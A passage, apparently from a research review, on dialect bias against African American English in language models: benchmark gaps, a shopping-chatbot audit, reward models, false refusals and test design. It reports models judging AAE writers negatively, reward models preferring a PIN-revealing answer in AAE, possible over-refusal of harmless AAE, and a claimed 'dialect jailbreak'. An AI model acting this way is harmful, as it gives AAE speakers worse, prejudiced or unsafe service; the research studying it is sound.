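Deas and colleagues also hid a phrase in each text and measured how well GPT-3, T5 and BART predicted it from the rest. Together with the rewriting task, this covered six models, counting both versions of Flan-T5 as one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are missing from this test because OpenAI didn't provide their token probabilities. These are the perplexities for two of the models:

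| Hidden text | GPT-3, AAE | GPT-3, SAE | BART, AAE | BART, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase | 12.2 | 8.8 | 3,901 | 3,015 |
| Noun phrase | 21.0 | 17.6 | 5,857 | 5,437 |
| Random words | 8.0 | 8.8 | 2,560 | 2,343 |

The dialect gap was largest for verb phrases, at 0.33 nats for GPT-3 and 0.26 for BART. This makes sense, since many of AAE's distinctive features are in its verbs. For random words, GPT-3 did slightly better on AAE.

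This is a weaker test of comprehension than rewriting, because the model gets credit only for the original phrase. If the hidden word in "He ___ at the gym" is "be", a model that predicts "stay" may still have understood the context. BART also seems to have been poor at the task in both dialects, with perplexities in the thousands.

### The same problem in both dialects

Researchers don't need human raters to score a model on problems with known answers. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 problems in both SAE and AAE. The problems come from seven existing tests and cover algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning.

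Thirteen people who described themselves as proficient AAE speakers rewrote the SAE problems. Those who worked on the algorithm problems had a background in computer science. The rewriters could add filler words but could not change numbers, names or code. A second speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information. The researchers then used GPT-4o to flag rewrites that might have changed the meaning, and checked those by hand.

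Here is part of one pair:

| SAE | AAE |
|---|---|
| He has applied for help from the school | He done ask the school fo' help |
| which has decided to cover half the cost | they gon' be coverin' half the trip cost |
| How much money is John missing | How much money John be missin' |

The trip costs $300. The school pays $150 and John has $50, so he still needs $300 − $150 − $50 = $100. The model receives each version of the problem separately, with instructions in the same dialect to put its final answer between two tags. A program extracts the answer, and the model passes if the answer is 100.

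After all the problems, each pair has one of four outcomes. Suppose a model gets these results on 300 pairs:

| | AAE right | AAE wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SAE right | 250 | 26 |
| SAE wrong | 8 | 16 |

Its accuracy is 276/300 = 92% on SAE and 258/300 = 86% on AAE, a dialect gap of 6 percentage points. The gap depends only on the pairs with different outcomes: (26 − 8)/300 = 6%. Lin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which also compares these two numbers. In its simplest form:

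(26 − 8)² / (26 + 8) ≈ 9.5

If dialect made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so this gap is statistically significant. The 8 problems that the model solved only in AAE suggest that some of the 26 it failed only in AAE reflect general unreliability rather than dialect.

### Results on ReDial

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024. All did worse on AAE, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. The table shows six of them, with gaps in percentage points calculated before rounding:

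| Model | SAE | AAE | Gap | Gap when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's gap by more than half but nearly doubled GPT-4's. o1 already reasons before answering, so the researchers didn't ask it to, but its gap was still significant.

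The averages for all 13 models, without step-by-step instructions, show a gap on every kind of problem. The paper's main results swap the labels for logic and mathematics, as its appendix makes clear, so this table corrects them:

| Problems | SAE | AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 63.2% | 56.3% | 6.9 |
| Mathematics | 76.8% | 70.6% | 6.2 |
| Logic | 62.2% | 56.4% | 5.8 |
| Planning | 30.2% | 21.2% | 9.0 |

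A planning problem lists the steps of a project, how long each takes and which must come first, then asks for the shortest possible total time. GPT-4o's accuracy on these problems fell from 78.3% in SAE to 31.2% in AAE, a drop that accounts for about 80% of its overall gap. With step-by-step instructions, it scored 76.2% in SAE and 66.2% in AAE. Perhaps the AAE wording made GPT-4o more likely to answer without working through the problem. If so, much of its original gap had little to do with misunderstanding the words.

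Telling the models to rephrase the question in SAE before answering generally improved accuracy in both dialects. But their accuracy on AAE with rephrasing was still lower than on SAE without it, and the longer answers cost more. Rephrasing can't fix a misreading if the model makes the same mistake when it rephrases, as GPT-4 did with the broken controllers.

Unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the gap for the larger models either. Llama 3.1 70B had an average perplexity of 17.5 on the AAE problems and 9.4 on the SAE ones. The researchers added typos to the SAE problems until they were as hard to predict as the AAE ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium still did worse on the AAE problems, although the smaller Phi-3 Mini did not.

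### Misread words and reasoning errors

A wrong answer doesn't show what went wrong. These are four possible responses to John's problem:

| The model's working | Final answer | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The school lends John $150, so he must find 300 − 50 | 250 | Misread "coverin'" |
| The school pays 150, and 300 − 150 − 50 = 90 | 90 | Arithmetic |
| 300 − 50 = 250 | 250 | Unclear |
| The school pays 150, so John needs 100 | 100, outside the tags | Misread or ignored the instructions |

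In the third response, the model may have misunderstood the sentence about the school, or understood it but failed to use it. A researcher could ask "How much will the school pay?" in a new conversation. If the model answers $150, it can understand the sentence, and the mistake is more likely to be in its reasoning.

Replacing one phrase at a time is a stronger test than reading the model's written reasoning, which isn't always a reliable account of how it reached its answer. If changing only "they gon' be coverin'" to "they will cover" repeatedly turns a wrong answer into a right one, that phrase probably caused the error. Replacing other phrases, and rewording the SAE version, would show how often rewording alone changes the answer.

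Lin and colleagues describe several kinds of error. In one problem, GPT-4o had to work out how many more movies than books there are in a series with 8 books and 10 movies. The problem also included the number of books someone had read (19) and movies they had watched (61). GPT-4o ignored these extra numbers in SAE but not in AAE. This looks like a reasoning error, though the AAE wording may have made it harder to tell which numbers mattered. In the algorithm problems, GPT-4o sometimes missed an instruction to give its code a particular name. Correct code with the wrong name fails the automatic tests, so this misreading looks like a programming error.

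In a third example, the AAE version of a problem about a bakery says that Saturday's apple pie sales were 4 boxes lower than Sunday's. It then compares Sunday with Saturday and mentions "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, noticed that this contradicted the 4, and got stuck. Many people would probably read it the same way, so the fault may lie in the rewrite rather than the model. *The Dialect Tax* found other mistakes in ReDial, including a coding problem in which a function name had replaced the word "sequence".

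### Ceiling and floor effects

A test can miss a dialect gap if its problems are too easy. On the elementary and middle-school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.3% in SAE and 93.0% in AAE. This doesn't show that it understands AAE as well as SAE. In John's problem, a model that recognizes only "half", "$50" and "$300" could guess the rest, because few other calculations would make sense.

The gap in accuracy also shrinks as models approach 100%, so it helps to compare error rates too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97% on the mathematics problems in SAE and 93% in AAE, a gap of only 4 points, but its error rate more than doubled, from 3% to 7%. Newer models score closer to 100% on ReDial as a whole, although GPT-5.5 still scored about 3 points lower in AAE when *The Dialect Tax* reran a corrected version with step-by-step reasoning.

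Problems that are too hard also hide the gap. Llama 3 8B solved only 2.5% of the planning problems in SAE and 6.7% in AAE. With so few correct answers, the reversed gap is weak evidence about comprehension. The low scores may also partly explain the model's small overall gap.

Harder problems would leave more room for a gap in scores between dialects, but they mostly make the reasoning harder. A more direct test of comprehension would make the answer depend on the dialect feature. "Marcus been sold that car" means he sold it long ago, so a test could ask whether the sale was recent, then ask the same question about "Marcus sold that car a long time ago". The reasoning is trivial in both versions, so a wrong answer on only the AAE version is much easier to interpret.

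### Auditing a shopping chatbot

Most people don't ask chatbots to solve logic puzzles. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, propose testing a chatbot with requests that suit its purpose. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a chatbot and find a way to send it messages.
2. Collect realistic requests, ideally from users.
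3. Put the requests into the relevant dialects, and optionally add typos or informal punctuation.
4. Send the requests and define what counts as a good response.
5. Compare the quality of the responses across dialects.

An outsider can do all this without access to the model's probabilities or training data. The researchers tried it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, starting with example questions that Amazon had published. They used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based conversion software, to produce versions in AAE and four other dialects. They then made each version progressively less formal by removing capital letters and punctuation and adding typos. They entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's app.

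The researchers checked whether Rufus's responses were wrong and whether they showed uncertainty, for example by requesting more details. Wrong answers were significantly more common for AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than for SAE. Uncertain responses were also significantly more common for Indian and Singaporean English, but the researchers report no such result for AAE. Typos made the responses worse, though among prompts with typos, only Singaporean English had significantly more wrong answers than SAE.

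Much of the problem came from one feature, the absent copula. When a question about a specific product included a form of "to be", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the question left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed 69% of the time (25 of 36). It searched for other products instead of answering.

If every question had the same 24 versions (six dialects at four levels of formality), the 144 prompts behind these percentages came from only six questions. The errors may also have a cause other than dialect. Without "is", the question looks like the keywords people type into a search box, so Rufus may have treated it as a search. Testing SAE fragments such as "jacket machine washable" would show whether this happens to everyone who leaves words out. AAE speakers get the wrong result either way, but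 knowing the cause would help Amazon fix it.

Harvey and colleagues also tested a faster method for chatbots that are slow to query by hand. They built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. Given the same prompts, the copy matched the real chatbot more than 90% of the time in whether its response expressed uncertainty. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to test whether the answers were right.

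### What speakers actually type

ReDial's problems probably don't much resemble the messages AAE speakers send to chatbots. Few people would write a formal list of ordering constraints in any dialect and then add "gotta" and "'em". The question "How much money John be missin'" is also odd, because habitual "be" doesn't suit a shortfall for a single trip. ReDial's writers edited the SAE text directly, which may have encouraged them to add dialect features to nearly every sentence. By contrast, many of the interview excerpts that De Timmerman and colleagues studied contained none of the features they looked for.

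The writers were not a broad sample of speakers either. Of the 11 who gave details about themselves, nine were men, all were between 23 and 35, and all had university degrees. Some of their rewrites also change more than the dialect. One set of AAE instructions misspells "then" as "tehn", and the AAE version of one coding problem adds explanations of the examples. Such explanations could make a problem easier, which might be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the algorithm problems in AAE (80.6%) than in SAE (77.1%).

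The Rufus prompts are closer to everyday use, but software converted them into AAE, so they wouldn't include a phrase like "he faded". Harvey and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence about text with AAE features rather than about how Rufus treats Black customers. They recommend collecting requests from AAE speakers where possible and want to compare the results with those from automatic conversion.

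If researchers collect those requests by asking people to write in AAE, the writers may exaggerate it, as ReDial's writers perhaps did. But existing chat logs miss the AAE of speakers who have given up on the chatbot or switched to SAE. It might be better to give speakers a task, such as finding out whether a jacket is washable, and let them ask however they like. They could then say what they meant, which would give researchers an answer key for each message.

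## Reward models and preference training in current systems

Developers now rely heavily on preference training to make chat models harmless. They show the model examples of good answers, have people or other language models rank its answers, and train it to write more like the higher-ranked ones. They also use this training to make the model helpful, so the training's effect on AAE is harder to isolate than that of GeDi or a toxicity filter.

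### How preference training works

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, describe two stages that follow pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text. In preference tuning, the developer uses comparisons between answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

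1. Language models write two or more answers to each prompt.
2. A person or another language model picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores.
4. The chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model usually learns by turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

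probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.

In the last step, the algorithm also penalizes the chat model for moving too far from its starting point. Ideally, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

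The rule resembles GeDi's, but it applies to whole answers, and training builds the change into the model's parameters. A smaller β gives the reward model more influence. Suppose an AAE answer and an SAE answer start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the AAE answer 0.5 lower. With β = 0.1, the SAE answer becomes e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the AAE answer.

Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect the trained chat model. If a reward model scored every answer to an AAE prompt 0.5 lower, the reduction would cancel out when the probabilities are rescaled, and training would produce the same chat model.

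Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model on the rankings directly. The chat model can then act as a reward model, because the change in an answer's log-probability serves as its score:

score = ln(new probability / old probability)

### Where a dialect error could enter

Annotators can introduce errors when they rank answers. Suppose a user writes "My aunt been had that car" and asks about its brakes. "Been had" here means that she got the car long ago and still has it. An annotator who doesn't know this may think she no longer owns the car and prefer an answer that makes the same mistake, and the reward model will learn to reward such answers. An annotator who finds the message rude may prefer a refusal.

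Outsiders often can't check who annotated a preference dataset. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI reported annotator demographics for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, but that most human-written preference datasets since then have not included them.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4 supplied the rankings for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied. If a judge wrongly rates AAE as toxic, as most of the models in Törnberg's experiment apparently did, a model trained on its rankings can learn the same error.

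The reward model can also learn to favor misleading features even when the rankings it is trained on are good. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests how surface features of an answer affect preference models. Across these features, the models' choices conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of evaluations. The average mismatch fell by 6.9% after training on extra examples in which the answer with the misleading feature loses. Developers could try the same approach with dialect, using pairs in which the worse answer is in SAE.

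Another likely cause is the scarcity of AAE in training data. Mire and colleagues found that AAE is underrepresented in the preference datasets used to train the reward models they tested, so these models had few examples of how a good answer to an AAE question differs from a bad one.

### Dialect gaps before and after training

The closest before-and-after evidence on current methods covers US, Indian and Nigerian English, but not AAE. Ryan and colleagues tested two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chat models built on them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 DPO, Starling and Zephyr. They also tested the version of each chat model between its two training stages, except for Llama 2 Chat, whose intermediate version Meta had not released.

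The test uses transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word without saying forbidden words. The model reads a conversation up to just before the correct guess and has to name the word. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 got about 5% right and Mistral about 8%, and accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point between dialects. After fine-tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

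Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. These are the gains in accuracy for two models built on Mistral, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuned model | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English | Added gap, Nigerian | Added gap, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 | 8.4 | 16.0 |

Preference tuning had a much smaller effect. Turning Mistral SFT into Zephyr significantly improved accuracy on US English, while turning OpenChat into Starling produced no significant changes. In these models, the example answers seem to affect the gap more than the rankings do.

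Fine-tuning helped every group in the table, whereas detoxification in the 2021 experiments made predictions worse on both dialects. The gap grew because fine-tuning helped speakers of US English most.

Part of the added gap may also have existed before fine-tuning. A base model that gets only 5% to 8% right can't show much of a gap, even if it understands one dialect far better. Fine-tuning could have exposed the difference by teaching the models to play the game. Measuring loss on the same transcripts before and after fine-tuning would help check this, since a base model can predict text without following instructions.

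The result is also weak evidence about toxicity mitigation. The fine-tuning data mostly teaches general instruction following, so harmlessness training may have contributed little. The conversations aren't paired, so the games could differ in difficulty. Nigerian English and AAE are also different varieties with different histories, so we can't assume the numbers apply to AAE.

In the same study, about 13% of Tülu's fine-tuning data was in languages other than English, mostly by accident, and the model improved in most of the nine languages tested. It got worse at answering questions in Bengali, which had only 71 examples. If dialects work similarly, a modest amount of AAE in the fine-tuning data might narrow the gap.

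Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, did test AAE. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards:

| Measure on AAE questions | With safeguards | Uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Readability score (higher means simpler) | 57.3 | 63.6 |

Accuracy hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers conclude that safeguards may limit a model's tendency to give AAE users simpler explanations. But they give no SAE results for the uncensored version, so that version may simplify its explanations for everyone. Uncensored models are also usually made by modifying a finished chat model, which doesn't restore the model as it was before safety training.

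In the main experiment, all seven models did worse on AAE. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on humanities questions, for example, fell from 80.4% to 68.7%. Some of this drop may come from the language model that converted the questions to AAE, which in one case replaced "is true" with "hold weight". Still, prompting GPT-4 to recognize different varieties of English and explain clearly, among other instructions, reduced its overall gap from 10.7 to 4.8 points. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from how the model processes the question rather than from missing knowledge.

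### Reward models' accuracy on AAE

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. The researchers removed programming questions and converted the prompts and both answers in the remaining 1,843 items into AAE, using VALUE's grammar rules and PhonATe's spelling rules.

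All 17 reward models did worse on the AAE versions. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. Here are five of the models:

| Reward model | Accuracy on SAE | Change on AAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 82% | −7 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 80% | −7 |
| InternLM2 20B | 89% | −4 |
| Gemma 2B baseline | 71% | −2 |
| Mistral 7B Unified Feedback | 74% | −1 (not significant) |

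A 4-point drop in accuracy matters more when a model makes few errors to begin with. InternLM2's error rate rose from 11% to 15%, an increase of more than a third.

Some of these mistakes affect safety. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN. In the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Another reward model made the opposite mistake with a question about where to euthanize a sick dog. In SAE, it scored a sympathetic answer that recommended a vet above a refusal, but in AAE it scored the refusal higher.

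The conversion rules left the question in the dog example unchanged, so the two versions differed only in the answers. The example therefore does not show a refusal of an AAE request. The rules also introduced odd spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload" in an answer about blood tests.

A broader problem with the accuracy result is that chatbots usually answer in SAE, even when the user writes in AAE, so a reward model in real training will mostly compare SAE answers. Converting only the prompts to AAE would show more directly whether a user's dialect leads the reward model to pick the wrong answer.

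### Whether reward models favor SAE

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of AAE and SAE versions of the same text. They report effect sizes, which divide the average difference in scores by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Positive numbers here mean higher scores for SAE:

| Texts compared | Range of effect sizes | Result for the 17 reward models |
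|---|---|---|
| Answers converted into AAE by rules | 0.44 to 1.03 | All favored SAE |
| Human-written pairs | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 favored SAE, 9 favored AAE, 2 showed no significant difference |

Reward models appear to have a large and universal bias against AAE when the AAE text is generated by rules, but on text written by people, more models favored AAE than favored SAE. Citing only the first result greatly overstates how consistent the evidence is.

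The human-written texts are mostly tweets from the collections by Groenwold and colleagues and Deas and colleagues. They have no prompts, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty one, which doesn't happen in normal preference training. This makes the second result less relevant to chatbots, but it doesn't show that the first result is correct.

Editing could explain part of both results. The rule-based pairs were made by converting original SAE answers into AAE, while the human-written pairs were made by rewriting original AAE texts in SAE. A reward model that favored unedited text would therefore favor SAE in the rule-based pairs and AAE in the human-written ones. Adding SAE paraphrases of SAE texts and AAE paraphrases of AAE texts would show how much editing affects the results.

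For chat models trained with DPO, these scores also compare the model before and after preference training, although Mire and colleagues don't present them that way. A DPO score is the change in a text's log-probability during that training. If the SAE version of a text scores higher than the AAE version, training has increased the model's total loss on AAE relative to SAE, so the added gap is positive.

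Five of the 17 reward models are chat models of this kind. All five had positive added gaps on the rule-based pairs, but only Qwen1.5 7B Chat had one on the human-written pairs. The other four had negative gaps there, which means preference training made the AAE tweets more likely relative to their SAE versions. This interpretation assumes that the researchers compared each model with its version from before preference training, as their formula specifies. Length may also contribute, because if training lowered the probability of every token equally, the shorter version of each pair would become relatively more likely. Even so, these results are some of the only evidence on how preference training changes a model's loss on real AAE, and they don't show consistent harm.

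A further test measured whether reward models give higher scores to answers in the user's own dialect. After AAE prompts, all 17 scored SAE answers higher than AAE ones, with effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.85. After SAE prompts, the range was 0.39 to 0.96, so the user's dialect made little difference. These answers also came from the conversion rules, so the score gap could partly be a reasonable penalty for misspellings.

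Training with such a reward model would push a chat model toward SAE. Consistent with this, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six of its models had lower perplexity on SAE continuations than on AAE ones, even after an AAE opening. But a base model might show the same pattern, so we can't attribute it to preference training. Favoring SAE also isn't always harmful, since many AAE speakers want SAE answers from a chatbot.

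A reward model's bias doesn't always reach the chat model. Ryan and colleagues gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit about the best or worst countries, and its rankings closely matched those of US survey respondents. But the chat model Starling kept rankings much like those of its base model. The researchers suggest this is because questions about countries rarely came up in training. AAE may be rare enough for the same thing to happen, in which case preference training might do little to suppress AAE or to improve the model's answers to it.

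### "The Dialect Tax" at each stage

*The Dialect Tax* looks for dialect gaps at several stages, from tokenization to finished models. Nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families all had higher loss on the AAE versions of ReDial's problems, by an average of 0.56 nats. Accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower in AAE, while adding typos or translating the problems into other languages lowered it by at most 1.23 points.

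One possible cause of the accuracy gap is that tokenizers break unfamiliar AAE spellings into pieces. To test this, the study made nine chat models read the problems one character at a time. If the splitting caused the gap, this should have narrowed it, but the gap narrowed in four models and widened in five. The tokenizer could still have contributed during training, because all the models learned from normally tokenized text.

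The study also compared how training on different texts would change a model's parameters, using a similarity score where 1 means identical changes. AAE and SAE versions of the same problem averaged 0.35, about the same as an SAE problem and a copy missing 15% of its characters (0.36). Two unrelated SAE problems averaged 0.57. This suggests that models learn very different things from AAE and SAE versions of the same content. However, unrelated ReDial problems often share a format and many stock phrases, which could raise their similarity.

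For reward models, the study compared scores for the same correct answer after an SAE question and after its AAE version. These are the averages across ten reward models, with positive numbers meaning a higher score after SAE:

| Type of problem | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The favored dialect depended on the task, and the effect sizes were small, at 0.25 or less. The favored dialect also changed with the underlying model's training. The reward model that the research institute AI2 built on the base version of Llama 8B favored SAE by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favored AAE by 0.19.

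These differences may not affect a chat model. Preference training compares answers to the same question, so a bonus added equally to every answer to an SAE question cancels out. Dialect causes harm only if it changes which answer scores higher, and this test couldn't detect that because it used one answer per question.

*The Dialect Tax* trained no models, so it can't identify which stage caused the gap. The higher loss in base models shows that a gap exists before preference training. But some of that gap may come from the AAE texts being less predictable, and the study did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without a toxicity filter.

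### Whether models refuse harmless AAE more often

A safety-trained model can fail an AAE speaker by refusing a harmless request. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) calls this "false refusal" and says it happens when safe requests resemble unsafe ones. AAE seems likely to trigger it, since classifiers often mistake AAE for toxic language. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones, so stricter safety training could make the problem worse.

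There is little direct evidence that this happens, though. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. They changed only the instruction before each opening. Qwen 3 8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B almost never refused outright, but it often failed to complete the sentence in other ways, such as by asking for the full prompt. The researchers call these "soft refusals":

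| Instruction to Gemma | Soft refusals | Share of openings |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 95 | 4.3% |
| AAE | 116 | 5.2% |
| SAE, from a user who says he is a Black man | 630 | 28.4% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. Plain SAE got past the model's safeguards just as well as AAE did. Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which AAE gets past the safeguards, but they are comparing AAE with prompts in which users stated their race. Stating an identity had a much larger effect than dialect, and not only for Black users. The versions in which the user was a white or Singaporean man together produced another 848 soft refusals.

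The AAE condition also relies on a single instruction, which begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and then becomes garbled. The sentence openings stayed in SAE. Gemma may have requested the full prompt simply because the sentence was unfinished.

There is even less evidence on guard models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tests three of them on implicit hate speech and on harmless texts that resemble it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best English score was 0.87, and human annotators scored 0.99. This shows that guard models make mistakes outside their intended task, but the study compares languages, not dialects of English.

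It remains an open question whether safety-trained models refuse harmless requests more often when they are written in AAE. A good test would use ordinary requests written by AAE speakers, such as questions about how to kill weeds or get out of a lease, along with matched SAE versions. It should also include harmful requests, because a model that misunderstands AAE could wrongly comply as well as wrongly refuse.

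### Prejudice after safety training

Preference training can also hide prejudice against AAE speakers without removing it. In a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, language models asked directly about African Americans described them with words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent", *UChicago News* reported. When the models saw only a text in AAE, they judged its writer negatively. Abdullah and Orji (2026) report in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* that the study found human-feedback training did not reduce this covert prejudice and widened the gap between what the models said openly about Black people and what they associated with AAE.

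Abdullah and Orji extended the method to housing. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in AAE and SAE, and measured how likely each model was to use words such as "reliable" or "shady" to describe the writer as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. On average, negative words were about 17% more likely after AAE than after SAE, and "shady" was 74% more likely for neighbors.

The overall effect is small. Replacing the dialect text with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue, shifted the probabilities only modestly less. The models were also more likely to use both words in some pairs of opposites, such as calling AAE writers both "dirty" and "clean" as roommates, which doesn't look like a simple stereotype. The pattern across models is more convincing, because all ten linked AAE roommates more strongly with negative words. The ten include both base and instruction-tuned models, but the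 study doesn't compare the same model before and after safety training.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) tested three models that had been through preference training. The models rated AAE tweets lower than their SAE versions on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the differences grew when the models saw the two versions side by side. The increase matters for uses that involve comparison, such as ranking job applicants. But the SAE versions, taken from the Groenwold pairs, were tidier than the original tweets, so the tweets' lower ratings for "sophistication" may partly reflect casual writing rather than dialect.

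Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the bias on several traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

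## Designing a test that isolates the effect of mitigation

A developer could measure the added gap, which tests of a finished model alone can't show, like this:

1. Decide how large an added gap is acceptable and how many pairs of texts it takes to detect one.
2. Train two versions of a model that differ only in the mitigation.
3. Test both on harmless AAE, harmless SAE, toxic AAE and toxic SAE.
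4. Repeat the test at several strengths of mitigation.
5. Repeat it on SAE with spelling errors, to check whether mitigation made the model worse at unusual text in general.

### Two versions of one model

If the mitigation acts while the model writes, as GeDi does, the developer can compare the model with it on and off. Training methods are harder to isolate because any extra training changes a model. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore gave two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, the same amount of training. Both copies were trained on the same 60,000 general instructions in several languages. One also got 20,000 English safety examples, and the other got 20,000 more general instructions.

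The same reasoning applies to filters. If a toxicity filter removes 40% of the documents before pretraining, the comparison model should be pretrained on a random 60% of the original documents. Otherwise the test mixes the effect of the filter with the effect of having less data.

### Four sets of text

Each of the four sets rules out a different problem:

| Set | Good result after mitigation | What it rules out |
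|---|---|---|
| Harmless AAE | Almost no loss of utility | Mitigation harms AAE speakers |
| Harmless SAE | Almost no loss of utility | Mitigation makes the model worse in general |
| Toxic AAE | Much less toxicity | Mitigation doesn't work on AAE |
| Toxic SAE | Much less toxicity | Mitigation doesn't work at all |

If utility falls on both harmless sets, the difference between the two falls is the added gap.

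The harmless and toxic texts should cover the same topics. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for ten African languages, has two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario, so that only the intent changes. A similar AAE test might start with a tenant whose heating is broken. The harmless request is "My landlord been knew about the heat. What should I write him?" and the toxic one is for a message full of threats. Each also needs an SAE version. The harmless one could begin "My landlord has known about the heat for a long time."

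As in any paired test, AAE speakers, not a classifier, should decide which texts are toxic, and swearing should match within each pair. The Groenwold pairs would need editing first, because Harvey and colleagues found that the AAE tweet contained more swear words than its SAE version in over 10% of pairs, even without counting the n-word.

### What to measure

No single measure catches every kind of damage:

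| Measure | Texts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | All four sets | Total loss on each text |
| Writing quality | Harmless | Which version's answer AAE speakers prefer, without knowing which is which |
| Comprehension | Harmless | Correct answers to questions that depend on the dialect |
| Wrongful refusal | Harmless | Refusals and evasive answers |
| Toxicity | Toxic | AAE speakers' ratings of the output |

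Mitigation should raise loss on the toxic sets, since it is meant to make such text less likely. But loss isn't enough as the only measure, because an output filter can remove nearly all AAE from a model's answers while barely changing the loss.

The harmless sets should include requests that look risky, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", because ordinary tasks rarely trigger a model's safety training. The test should also measure how useful the answers are, not only how often the model refuses. On two of the three sets of risky-looking requests that Yoon and colleagues used, safety training hardly changed the refusal rate but made the answers less useful, and they tended to be less practical and less complete.

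*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) recommends measuring refusals of harmless requests separately from compliance with harmful ones, because an overall refusal rate mixes the two. Some refusals are also reasonable. When Kondapally and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the traits of tweet authors, it refused for 42% of AAE tweets and 39% of SAE tweets. The reason it gave was usually that it shouldn't profile people, and refusing on those grounds isn't obviously a mistake.

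If a language model judges the answers, its dialect bias may affect the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it rates the same model before and after a change, as long as the biases stay the same. They cancel less well when mitigation changes the dialect of the model's answers. For example, if the unmitigated model answers in AAE and the mitigated one in SAE, a judge that prefers SAE will rate the mitigated model's answers too highly, which will hide some of the harm.

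### Why toxicity has to fall equally in both dialects

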